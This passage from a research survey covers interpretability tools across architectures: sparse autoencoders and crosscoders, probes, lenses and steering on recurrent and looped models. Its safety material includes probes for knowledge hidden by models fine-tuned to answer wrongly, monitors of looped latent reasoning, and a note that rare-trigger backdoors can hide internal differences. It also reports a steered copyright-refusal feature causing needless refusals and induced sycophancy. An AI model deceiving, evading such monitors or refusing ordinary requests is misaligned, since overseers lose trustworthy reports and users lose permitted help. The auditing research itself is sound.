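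Matching features between models can save some labelling, because a label written for a feature in one model may also fit the matching feature in the other. But researchers still have to train an SAE on the new model first.

### Converting a dictionary through a map

A fitted map avoids that training by sending the new model's activations through the old SAE. Using the forward map M and the reverse map N from the previous section, the reconstruction for model B is

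ĥ_B = M·SAE_A(N h_B + c) + b

The calculation converts B's activation into A's space, applies A's dictionary there and converts the result back. This is equivalent to using a new SAE for B with directions M d_i and encoder weights Nᵀe_i. The directions follow the same conversion rule as steering vectors, and the encoder weights follow the same rule as probes.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested this on three pairs of models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 families. The models in each pair differed mainly in size. The researchers fitted the maps in both directions together, with a penalty when one map failed to undo the other.

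The converted dictionaries were better than random ones but clearly worse than SAEs trained on the larger model, and they left up to 42% of the variance in Gemma-2-9B unexplained. One reason is that the smaller model has fewer dimensions. Features converted from Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions, span at most 512 of the 768 dimensions in Pythia-160M, so they cannot represent anything in the remaining 256.

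A converted dictionary was more useful as a starting point. When Chen and colleagues continued training it on Pythia-160M, it needed 30–50% less computation than an SAE trained from scratch to explain about 90% of the variance, even counting the computation used to fit the maps.

They also examined which kinds of feature converted well. A language model rewrote sentences to change their meaning but keep their structure. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". Features active in both sentences, such as one for the last comma in a list, counted as structural, while those active only in the first, such as one for food, counted as semantic. The researchers then measured how similarly each feature contributed to next-token predictions before and after conversion.

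In the GPT-2 pair, structural features converted fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to convert either very well or badly. Features that matter for safety, such as those for deception or weapons, would count as semantic, so researchers would need to check each one after conversion rather than rely on a good average score.

### Training one dictionary on several vision models

Joint training gives each feature a separate direction in every model but a common number i. In a crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, the activation f_i is also common to both models. The crosscoder computes it from their activations together and reconstructs each model with its own directions:

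ĥ_A = Σ f_i d_i^A,  ĥ_B = Σ f_i d_i^B

Training minimises the sum of the two reconstruction errors while keeping few features active. The vectors d_i^A and d_i^B can have different numbers of entries, so the method works for models of different widths.

Researchers can use a universal SAE while running only one of the models it was trained on. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) gave each model its own encoder. At each training step, they used one randomly chosen model's encoder to compute the feature activations, and trained the SAE to reconstruct every model's activations from them. They trained it on the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard ViT, which differ in training data and objective but are all vision transformers.

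More than 1,000 of the 6,144 features were active about equally often in all three models, but not necessarily on the same parts of the same pictures. When a feature was active in DINOv2, it was active in both other models only about 27% of the time on average. The figures were 33% for ViT and 34% for SigLIP. Agreement was higher for the features that contributed most to the reconstruction.

Only 23–38% of the universal SAE's features had a close match in an SAE trained on one of the models alone. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that joint training finds common concepts that separate training misses. But two ordinary SAEs trained on the same model also differ considerably, so some of the mismatch may be variation between runs.

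Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, added a model with a really different architecture, the convolutional network ConvNeXt. Their SAE has one dictionary shared by all the models and an equally large private dictionary for each model. A learned gate sets how much of each feature belongs to the shared dictionary.

With ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, the common and private dictionaries together explained about 60% of the variance, and the common one alone explained about 54%. Both figures were slightly higher when ConvNeXt replaced SigLIP. Although ConvNeXt was the only convolutional network of the three, it depended least on its private dictionary, which explained 6% of its variance, compared with about 20% for DINOv2.

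However, the models may use the common dictionary differently. Zhu and Luo first randomly project each model's activations into a 768-dimensional space, which leaves different models' vectors for the same picture roughly perpendicular. If three models activated the same features equally strongly, the dictionary would produce the same vector for all three. A single vector can explain at most about a third of the total variance of three perpendicular ones. The dictionary explained more than half, so the models must activate partly different features.

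A retrieval test on all four models also suggests that the agreement is loose. Researchers used a picture's shared features in one model to search for the same picture among 5,000 in another. The top result was correct only 3% of the time, though that is far above the 0.02% expected by chance.

### Training one dictionary on several language models

The most thorough test on language models is Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*. They trained one dictionary on Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 models with about 1 billion parameters each. All four are transformers, but they come from different developers and divide text into different tokens. The training had four main steps:

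1. Cut the text into short stretches that end at a token boundary in every model, and record each model's activation at the end of each stretch.
2. Let each model's encoder score all the features. Rescale the scores so that no model dominates, add them up and activate the 128 highest-scoring features.
3. Half of the time, let one random model choose the features by itself, so that the dictionary also works when only that model is available.
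4. Reconstruct each model from its own feature activations and also from those of every other model.

The dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variance when used on one model at a time, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs and 76.0% for a universal SAE trained on the same models. When 128 features were selected separately for each model on the same stretch of text, an average of 59 were common to all four models.

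Part of this agreement arises because the training rewards it. The labels are better evidence because the training did not optimise them. Ognev and colleagues took feature labels with a clarity score of 0.9 or more in at least one model and tested them on all four models. The average clarity was still 0.85. But this result covers only the 17% of features that had such a label.

The features agreed less in their effects. Scores for each feature's influence on a model's output correlated at only about 0.48 between models. Steering with the same feature often moved all the models towards the same concept, but the strength and side effects varied. A label that accurately describes a feature in a new model may therefore be a poor guide to steering with it.

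Ognev and colleagues then froze the dictionary and added new models to it. They trained a separate encoder and set of directions on each new model's activations, using the original models' choices of features as a guide, so that the existing feature labels carry over to the newly fitted directions.

| Model added | Explained variance relative to its own SAE |
|---|---|
| Each original model, left out of training and added later (average) | 98% |
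| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 101% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B, from another developer | 101% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, a hybrid | 97% |

Qwen3.5-2B is the only model in the set with a substantially different architecture. Like the larger Qwen3.5-9B, it mixes standard attention with recurrent layers, which make up three of every four blocks. Its feature activations correlated with those of the original models about as strongly as the original models' activations correlated with one another. When the researchers attached Qwen3.5-2B through a linear map instead, explained variance fell to 67% of the level its own SAE achieved.

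This is the best evidence so far that a labelled dictionary can be extended to a partly recurrent model, but it comes from one small hybrid, and the dictionary describes the residual stream at one depth, not the recurrent state. High explained variance alone would not show that the features kept their meanings, because newly trained directions could reconstruct the activations even if the old labels no longer fitted. Ognev and colleagues checked six labelled features individually and found that they responded to the same contexts in the hybrid.

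*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) instead converts every model's activations into a common space and trains a single SAE there. The SAE was trained on activations from Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3, and left 13–15% of their variance unexplained. It left 11% unexplained for OLMo, which it wasn't trained on. These figures are measured within the common space, so they don't include any information lost in the conversion.

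### Why joint training favours common features

A joint loss adds up the errors for all the models, so a feature that reduces the error in several of them can lower the loss more than one that helps a single model. Suppose the dictionary has room for one more feature. The first candidate would reduce the error by 1 in each of models A and B, for a total of 2. The second would reduce it by 1.5 in B and do nothing for A. Training will select the first, even though the second describes B better.

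A crosscoder can therefore overstate how much two models have in common and miss what is new in one of them. Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge the same pressure in universal SAEs, although theirs did find some features active only in DINOv2, such as ones for lines converging towards a vanishing point. With a frozen dictionary, if a new model has a concept that no earlier model had, training may also assign it to an existing feature, making that feature's label wrong.

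Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) encountered this problem in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* when they compared an ordinary (dense) transformer with a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. An MoE has several alternative MLPs in each layer and sends each token through only a few of them. Both models had five layers and were trained on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories.

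A standard crosscoder classified many features as common to both models even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimated what the models share. But the models were trained separately, so their activations could be rotated copies of each other, in which case even a shared feature would be expected to have a cosine similarity near zero.

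They next forced some features to have identical directions in both models, to leave the others free to specialise. They found 18,940 common features, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the MoE. These counts depend heavily on the cutoff. A feature counted as specific to the dense model if its direction in the MoE was less than about 60% as long as in the dense model, so many of these features could still play a substantial part in the MoE. Requiring identical directions also makes little sense if the models differ by a rotation. The experiment shows that a crosscoder can be trained across this architectural difference, but not how many features the two designs share.

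### Looking for what is unique to a model

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, counter the bias by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. Features reserved for model A have no direction in model B, and vice versa, so B's reconstruction error can't push A's reserved features towards something the models have in common.

To test this on data with known answers, Jiralerspong and Bricken simulated two models with 2,048 concepts, of which 2.5% were unique to each model. Every type of crosscoder learned the unique concepts later than the common ones. The new design recovered more of them, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept, but it tended to produce more false positives. They consider this a good trade for safety audits, since researchers can check a false positive but may never notice a missing feature.

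They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, reserving 5% of the features for each model. One Qwen feature controlled alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. Narrower Qwen features concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and criticism of Chinese lending. A Llama feature made the model assert American superiority. A standard crosscoder found only one broad version of the Communist Party feature.

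In a second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B, researchers found a feature in GPT-OSS that controlled copyright refusals. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model then usually invented text instead of reproducing the protected work. The researchers had not known about this mechanism in advance, so the method can reveal unexpected behaviour.

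Jiralerspong and Bricken checked whether a feature was really unique by converting its direction through a separately fitted linear map, steering both models and having Claude rate how similar the results were. All the main features received the highest score for uniqueness. However, steering vectors often lose some of their effect in conversion, so a poor map could also make a feature appear unique. Jiralerspong and Bricken also stress that Llama may well represent the Communist Party's positions in some other way, and they claim only that Llama has no direct linear counterpart to Qwen's feature.

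The common features in the dictionary were also useful for translating a steering vector from Llama to Qwen. The researchers approximated a sycophancy vector in Llama as a weighted sum of common features, then added up the corresponding directions in Qwen. The translated vector made Qwen sycophantic in a very similar way.

These comparisons involved quite similar architectures, since Llama and Qwen are dense transformers and GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts transformer. The unique features concern politics, copyright and the model's identity, so they almost certainly come from differences in training. Nobody has yet shown that the method can isolate features that exist because of an architecture.

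Most of the supposedly unique features did not match any meaningful difference in behaviour, and some of the useful ones did not appear in every run. In five runs with different random seeds or reserved shares, the broad Communist Party feature appeared every time, the American one four times and the narrower Chinese ones two or three times. The absence of worrying features in a single run on a new model is therefore only weak evidence that the model has none.

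## Do the tools work when refitted on recurrent and looped models?

Probes, steering vectors and lenses mostly work when researchers refit them on recurrent and looped language models, often about as well as on transformers. But applying a tool only to the parts of the model where it works in a transformer can miss information, and sparse autoencoders need a different design before their output can replace what a model writes to its recurrent state. Researchers have found it much easier to read concepts from these models than to change how the models reason with them, although this is true of transformers too.

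### The first systematic test

In April 2024, Paulo and colleagues refitted steering vectors, the tuned lens and probes for hidden knowledge on recurrent models. Their closest comparison was between Mamba-2.8B and BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. For steering, they also compared RWKV-v5 with Llama-2, both with 7 billion parameters.

They made steering vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and survival instinct, and tested them on questions with two possible answers. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in BTLM. It had little or no effect on sycophancy or refusal in either model. RWKV responded less than Llama-2 for some behaviours, but its responses were steadier as the strength of the vector changed. Steering worked best at the middle layers in all the models.

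Steering also worked when they applied the difference-of-means formula to the recurrent state. In one example, they prompted RWKV for a story about dogs and added a vector for "use French" to its state just before the reply. RWKV wrote the story in French. Ordinary steering adds its vector at every token, but a change to the state can persist without being added again. Steering the state and the residual stream together had only a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, probably because a change to the residual stream already alters the state.

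The tuned lens gave better predictions than the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer directly to the activations of an earlier layer. Its predictions improved with depth, as they do in transformers. But in Mamba's first layers, it decoded the current token instead of the next one. This happens because Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions, not because it is recurrent.

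The test most relevant to safety checked whether probes could find the right answer when a model gave a wrong one. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on 11 tasks to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and incorrectly when it mentioned Bob. They then trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. Difference-of-means probes had an average AUROC of 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM, and logistic regression probes had 0.76 and 0.69.

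The results behind these averages varied widely between tasks. The difference-of-means probes scored about 0.98 on sentiment in both models but were close to chance on modular addition and squaring. Mamba was also poor at modular addition when answering honestly (0.59), so it may have had little knowledge for the probes to find. It did better at squaring (0.77), which suggests the probes missed some of what it knew. As with Nyoma's deception probes, the prompt triggered the wrong answers, so the result may not extend to spontaneous deception.

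### What the residual stream can miss

The probes and the tuned lens in that study used only the residual stream. Wang and Reid showed how much this can leave out by fitting Jacobian lenses to both the residual stream and the recurrent state of several Mamba models. For the state, they took derivatives with respect to its entries instead of the residual activations. Applying the lens and then the model's output layer gives a ranking of words.

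They tested the lenses on six kinds of task in which the model should use a concept that is not its final answer. For each prompt, they found the concept's best rank across all layers. The score is 1 if that rank is always first, about 0.5 if it is always tenth, and 0 if it is never in the top 100. The table shows the results for Mamba-2.

| Task | Residual lens | State lens | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
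| Multi-step questions | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Multilingual | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |

The state lens scored higher than the residual lens on all six tasks. Shuffling the state's entries reduced the scores to between 0.02 and 0.16, so the state having many more entries than the residual stream doesn't explain the result. Combining the two lenses raised scores further on five tasks, so neither location makes the other redundant. In the other three Mamba models, the best state lens beat the residual lens on four or five of the six tasks.

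On multi-step questions, the residual lens scored about the same on Mamba-2 as on the transformer Pythia-2.8B (0.475 and 0.470). On order of operations, it scored much lower on Mamba-2 (0.460 and 0.736).

The advantage on typo correction depends on when the state is read, because the current token adds the correction to the state. Reading the state just before that token's update changes the result for typo correction, but the results for the other tasks stay broadly the same.

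Checking only Mamba-2's residual stream partway through a prompt can miss information that is still readable in its recurrent state. One prompt begins "The US state where the Space Needle is located" and asks what lies across its northern border. The prompt never names Seattle, but both lenses detect it at the end of "Needle". While Mamba-2 processes "its northern border", Seattle falls outside the top 100 in every layer of the residual stream, then returns to first place at the last token. In the recurrent state at layer 28, it stays in first place throughout.

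The reverse happened in a question about the month whose birthstone is emerald. "May" became readable in the residual stream near the end but never entered the state lens's top 100. Mamba-2 answered both questions correctly. Wang and Reid chose these examples, so they show that both patterns can occur but not how often.

A test with lists of 80 words gives broader evidence that the state keeps earlier content readable. Near the end of a list, an average of 6.7 earlier words still appeared in the state lens's top five predictions for at least one layer of Mamba-2. When the researchers fitted the lens to only 23 of the 63 available layers, the average fell to 3.1. The residual lens on Pythia found 2.1 words, but this comparison puts the transformer at a disadvantage because it keeps earlier words in its attention memory, which the residual lens does not read.

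### Making a model say a word and making it reason

Wang and Reid then tested whether the directions they had found could control the models. In one test, they edited a model's activations to try to change its answer to a question such as "Name a country" from "Canada" to "Brazil". They counted an edit as successful if the new word entered the model's top five predictions.

They compared two ways of editing an activation x, using a direction a for the old word and b for the new one. Coordinate exchange swaps the amounts of a and b in x. If x already contains more of b than of a, the swap makes the new word less prominent. Their alternative, sign-guarded steering, always pushes from the old word towards the new one:

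x + |x·a| (b − a)

When applied to both the residual stream and the state of Mamba-2, exchange succeeded in 114 of 335 trials and sign-guarded steering in 333. Random changes of the same size as the guarded edits succeeded at most four times. When applied only to the state, exchange succeeded once and guarded steering 258 times. Researchers who tried only exchange might have concluded that the state has no influence on the model's output. However, guarded steering can make larger changes than exchange, so the comparison doesn't show that it works better at equal strength.

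Making a model say a word did not usually make it reason with the concept. In a two-step test, the researchers replaced an unstated concept that the model needed for its answer. For example, if the question asks for a first name and the edit replaces Einstein with Newton, the answer should change to "Isaac". With guarded edits in both places, this worked in only 4 of 90 trials on Mamba-1, 6 on Mamba-2 and none on Mamba-3. Often the model named the new concept instead, answering "Newton" rather than "Isaac".

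Recurrence is probably not the main reason for these failures, since the transformer Pythia also did poorly. It gave the requested answer in only 2 of 90 trials with guarded edits and 5 with exchange. The three Mamba models were also weak at the task to begin with, answering 20 to 27 of the 90 original questions correctly.

Editing two places can also work less well than editing one. On Mamba-3, guarded edits to the state alone produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, but editing the residual stream as well reduced this to zero. With an older edit formula, editing the state alone succeeded 12 times and editing both succeeded 14 times, so the two edits don't always interfere with each other.

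The combined edit may be too strong. In one trial with Mamba-1, guarded edits moved "Brazil" to rank 1 when applied to the residual stream and to rank 2 when applied to the state. Applying both moved it to rank 11,560, and the model produced a fragment of a word.

Readable content may also play little part in producing an answer. Wang and Reid removed the ten directions in Mamba-2's state that best captured the readable content, at each token and in all 33 layers they were editing. All 37 previously correct answers remained correct. The model may have used other directions that held the same information, but the lens alone could not have revealed this.

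### A dictionary for a matrix-shaped memory

The recurrent state is often a matrix instead of a single vector. In Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in the Qwen3.5 models, each token adds the product of two vectors to the state:

S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_(t−1) + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

α_t controls how much of the old state is kept, and β_t controls how strongly the new token is written. The key k_t works like a label for the stored value v_t. When a later token reads the state with a query q, this write contributes (q·k_t) v_t to the result, before any fading, so the value comes back only to the extent that the query matches the key.

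For example, the key (1, 2) and the value (3, 1) produce a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). The query (1, 0) retrieves (3, 1), while the query (2, −1) retrieves (0, 0) because it is at right angles to the key. Both rows are multiples of (3, 1), so the matrix has rank one, as does every Gated DeltaNet write.

A feature from a residual-stream SAE is a single vector, so it cannot replace such a write. Researchers could instead flatten the state into one long vector and train an ordinary SAE on that, but a feature could then be any matrix, including one that no single write can produce. For example, a matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere takes at least two writes, so a feature like that may combine information from several tokens.

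Young (2026) solved this in *WriteSAE* by requiring every feature to be the product of two vectors, which also reduces each feature from 16,384 numbers to 256. To test the features, Young replaced the model's own write at a token with the strongest active feature there, then measured how much the final predictions changed using KL divergence, which is 0 if they don't change. The table shows medians for one part of the state in three layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B.

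| Layer | Learned feature | No write | Random feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 |

Replacing the write with the learned feature kept the model's predictions closer to the original than deleting the write did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. Mamba-2 writes to memory differently, so Young used features that match its method, and the same was true at 88.1% of 2,500 positions.

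These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because they only show that replacing a write with a feature does less damage than deleting it. Judging by the medians, the replacement avoided about 63% of the damage from deletion in layer 9, but less than a third in the other two layers. It is also unclear how much the deleted writes matter. In another test on layer 9, deleting every write where certain features were active raised the model's prediction loss by only 0.005 bits per token, which is hard to reconcile with the much larger effects in the table.

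It is also unclear whether training with rank-one features is necessary. One can instead train an ordinary SAE on the flattened state and then convert each feature to its closest rank-one matrix. In layer 9 of the Qwen model, this method beat deletion at 91.4% of positions, compared with 91.3% for WriteSAE. WriteSAE did better on Mamba-2 (82.9% versus 76.3% in this comparison). On RWKV-7, both methods were close to chance.

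The method also failed on a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B. In one part of that model, features beat deletion at only 48% of 600 positions, which is about chance. Insufficient training was not the cause, since this dictionary reconstructed the state more accurately than the smaller model's dictionary did. Young suggests that reconstructing the state and matching individual writes are different goals, and that they diverge at larger scale. Good reconstruction alone therefore doesn't show that a dictionary for a new architecture contains the units the model uses.

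Young also used the state to steer what a model wrote. Young used a formula to choose a direction expected to promote a particular word, then added it to the state of Qwen3.5-0.8B at three consecutive tokens. For 300 words that the model had initially ranked between 100 and 1,000, the share that appeared in the text rose from 33% to 100%. None of the other 900 trials, which used other kinds of words, succeeded. The same method had no effect on Mamba-2 in 3,600 trials.

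### Hybrids already in use

Hybrids make this a practical problem. The Qwen3.5 hybrids are available in sizes from 0.8 billion to at least 27 billion parameters. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which combines Mamba-2, attention and mixture-of-experts layers, has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token.

A hybrid has a residual stream, a recurrent state and an attention memory. Wang and Reid examined only the first two in Nemotron, and found that intervening on them could have very different effects. They inserted a word such as "lightning" into the activations, asked the model what it had detected, and supplied the start of an answer saying it had noticed something. Nemotron named the word in 93 of 99 trials when it was in the state, but never when it was in the residual stream.

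But with the older edit formula, the residual stream was a better place to intervene than the state. Changing the residual stream produced the requested answer to 31 of 90 two-step questions, while changing the state produced none. The residual Jacobian lens was also less useful here than on Pythia, beating the simple logit lens on only one of the six reading tasks. A tool that works on both pure transformers and pure recurrent models may therefore still need testing on a hybrid.

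### Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times for each token, so its recurrence is through depth, whereas Mamba's is from one token to the next. The 2.6-billion-parameter version of Ouro, introduced in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), runs its 48 layers four times. Standard software for recording activations keeps one result per layer, so each loop overwrites the previous loop's results without any error message.

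Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, avoided this by treating every use of a layer as a separate layer. They also needed a separate lens for the end of each loop, because a lens aimed at Ouro's final output returned mostly punctuation in the first three loops. The separate lenses returned meaningful content. For a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the first loop contained words such as "footwear" and the second contained "Italy".

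Editing a concept in Ouro worked best when the edit was repeated in several loops. For example, an edit that replaced France with Canada in a question about a capital succeeded if the answer became Ottawa. Editing loops 2 to 4 changed the answer as intended in 38% of trials, about the same as in an ordinary transformer (42%). Editing only loop 2 worked in 21% of trials, because later loops partly rebuilt the original concept from the context. For the same reason, removing one concept's direction in loop 2 left every correct answer intact, while removing ten directions left only 14% intact. A team that removed only one direction could wrongly conclude that loop 2 was unimportant.

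The solution was different for Huginn, a model that repeats a block of four layers and receives the prompt again at each repetition. Its lenses worked only within about two repetitions of the point they were fitted to predict, and editing only near the end was as effective as also editing earlier. Lenses fitted at different repetitions were almost identical, so one could be used in place of the others. Ouro and Huginn were also trained differently, so these contrasts may not come from their architectures alone.

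Linear probes also work on looped models, though what they detect is less certain. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) used a probe on activations from the first 48 tokens of reasoning by a version of Ouro to predict whether the model would answer a logic problem correctly. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. Part of this could come from recognising hard questions, but when the model gave both a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe ranked the right one higher 74% of the time. A language model fine-tuned to read the same text did about as well, so much of the signal may be in the text itself.

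In another of Kirin's tests, which ranked finished answers, a probe trained on the last loop worked nearly as well on the first loop as a probe trained on the first loop. A probe for a looped model may therefore not need refitting for every loop. But steering along probe directions did not improve the model's answers.

A monitor may not always need to wait for the last loop. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) took eight models and applied each one's own output layer after every loop. In six of them, the top prediction for 76–89% of answer tokens was already final after the first loop. But many answer tokens are easy to predict, and the ones that matter most may take longer. In Wang and Reid's arithmetic example, Ouro settled on the answer only in the fourth loop.

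### Text diffusion models

Text diffusion models begin with masked tokens and fill them in over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two of these models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. They trained separate SAEs on activations from masked and visible tokens, and both kinds produced interpretable features. They also had to decide whether to steer every position or only those still masked. Replacing activations with the SAE's reconstruction, a standard check, usually makes a model's predictions worse, but in Dream's early layers it sometimes improved them.

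Steering with these features often worked better than in comparable left-to-right models. In the deepest layer tested, a score combining how strongly the intended concept appeared with how fluent the text was came to 0.38 for Dream and −0.02 for Qwen2.5-7B, though Qwen did better in one middle layer. Dream received the steering vector at each of 30 steps, so its advantage may come from repeated intervention rather than better features. Dream and LLaDA are still built from transformer layers, so the experiment mainly tests a new way of generating text and gives less evidence about how SAEs would work on a new kind of layer.

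## Does convergence justify expecting the tools to work on an architecture nobody has built?

Convergence is a good reason to try the existing tools on a new architecture, and to expect them to work for concepts such as "dog" or "French". It is not a good enough reason to trust an untested probe for deception or hidden aims, and it gives no indication of which part of the new system to probe. The argument for trusting the tools in advance needs five premises:

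1. The new system will learn from data and tasks similar to today's.
2. What converges includes directions that simple tools can find.
3. The concepts that matter for safety are among those that converge.
4. Researchers will know where in the system to look.
5. What a tool can read also drives the system's behaviour.

A probe that only monitors the system may not need the last premise, but steering does. If the five premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 33%. But refitting a tool to the new system doesn't strictly require convergence, so the tool could work even if this argument fails.

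### Why different systems might form the same concepts

The idea that networks share their building blocks predates the platonic representation hypothesis. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks, a claim they called universality. A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them. In AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet, they found units that respond to curves at a particular angle, and others that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which helps locate objects in front of a blurred background. They had not anticipated the second kind, so finding it in all four networks is more impressive than finding curve detectors.

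Olah and colleagues described this evidence as anecdotal, and all four networks were convolutional. They also warned that two units can be highly correlated and still detect different things, such as fur and a dog's body. The evidence would be stronger if the same pattern of weights connected matching features in several models. Researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" if universality held in its strongest form, but if it were mostly false, they would have to study a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

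The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives a reason to expect different architectures to learn similar representations. Most details of a physical system have no effect far away from it. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but its angle of rotation summarizes everything that matters to the rest of the machine. According to the hypothesis, many kinds of cognitive system will learn such summaries because they are useful for prediction, and the summaries will largely match human concepts.

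Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when one system's concept must be available to another. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). For someone who knows Λ, neither part gives any further information about the other.
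- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions for two distant samples of a gas at equilibrium. Either sample is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one sample provide no further information about those in the other.

If Bob's variable satisfies mediation, Alice's natural latent must be a function of it, because Bob's variable accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, including Alice's latent. The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether most flips in the first batch were heads. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that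 knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

But the theorem does not guarantee that a probe will work. Natural latents do not always exist, and the function that recovers Alice's variable from Bob's may be too complicated for a linear probe. Bob's variable could even be X₁ itself, since X₁ trivially satisfies mediation. A network that only stored a photograph's raw pixels could therefore meet the conditions without having computed anything about what the photograph shows.

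*Abstractions are not Natural* also disputes the wider hypothesis that a wide variety of systems will converge on the same abstractions. *Natural Abstractions*, by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, criticises the research programme's progress and its relevance to alignment. One difficulty for the hypothesis is that the details worth keeping depend on the task. A driver needs to know a car's speed, while a mechanic needs to know the state of its brakes.

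### What the transducer theorem adds

Two trained models never behave exactly alike. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) examines whether models that behave almost alike must still share internal structure.

The theory represents a model of the world as a transducer, a machine with hidden states. The transducer's current state and the action it receives determine the probabilities of its output and its next state. One simple transducer alternates between outputting 0 and 1 while the action is "continue", and pauses the cycle for one step when the action is "stay". It needs only two states. A version with four states could behave the same way, and merging those four states in pairs would give the two-state version.

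For transducers in general, convergence does not justify expecting the tools to work on an architecture nobody has built. Even some simple behaviours have implementations that share no common simplified version, even when the simplification is allowed large errors.

The answer is yes for the smallest linear transducers, whose state is a vector. Each combination of an action and an output multiplies the state by a matrix, and the probability of a whole sequence is

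P(outputs | actions) = λ M_n ⋯ M₂ M₁ ξ

where ξ is the initial state, M_t is the matrix for step t, and λ turns the final state into a probability. Take a behaviour that a linear transducer with finitely many dimensions can produce, and a second behaviour whose probabilities differ from it by at most ε. If ε is small enough, a linear map L turns the smallest linear transducer for the second behaviour into the smallest one for the first, with an error of at most 2Γε. The constant Γ depends on the first behaviour and can be large.

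This result is stronger than linear equivalence because L also preserves how the state changes over time. When the two behaviours are identical, adding v to one transducer's state has exactly the same effect on later outputs as adding L v to the other's. If real networks worked like this, probes and steering vectors could both carry over.

Cifuentes also studied predictive transducers, in which the hidden state gives no information about the future beyond what the visible history provides. For these transducers, similar behaviour guarantees similar structure only if the behaviours match after every possible history, including extremely unlikely ones. Otherwise, two behaviours can differ by as little as 2⁻ⁿ (about one in a million for n = 20) while every map between their smallest predictive transducers has an error of at least 1/2. A backdoor with a rare trigger is a difference of this kind,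 so two models could behave alike in almost every test and still have different internal structures.

The theorem applies to real networks only if they contain such transducers. Experiments have found states like those of predictive transducers in the residual streams of transformers, but Cifuentes knows of none that found linear transducers in modern models. The linear result also covers only the smallest implementations, and training is not guaranteed to produce one. The theory leaves out the non-linear steps between layers and does not specify where in a network the transducer would be.

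### Similar data and a narrow range of designs

A new language model will probably still learn to predict internet text, whatever its layers look like. But a system that learned mainly by trial and error in simulations, or from scientific instrument readings, would have less in common with today's models. Developers may also change training to change the representations. For example, *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes adding a training loss that encourages regular patterns of activation.

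Existing comparisons can't show how much such changes would matter, because the architectures they compare are so alike in other respects. Almost all the models learned by gradient descent from photographs, internet text or both, and most have a residual stream. Their representations could be similar because of the structure of the world, these shared choices or both. A model that learned from unfamiliar data and had no residual stream would be well outside the range of the evidence.

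Vision and language models agree to some extent despite learning from different kinds of data, and defenders of the convergence argument can cite this as evidence. But the models agree mainly on broad groupings, and both kinds of data reflect human choices, since people selected the photographs and wrote the text.

### Can simple tools find what converges?

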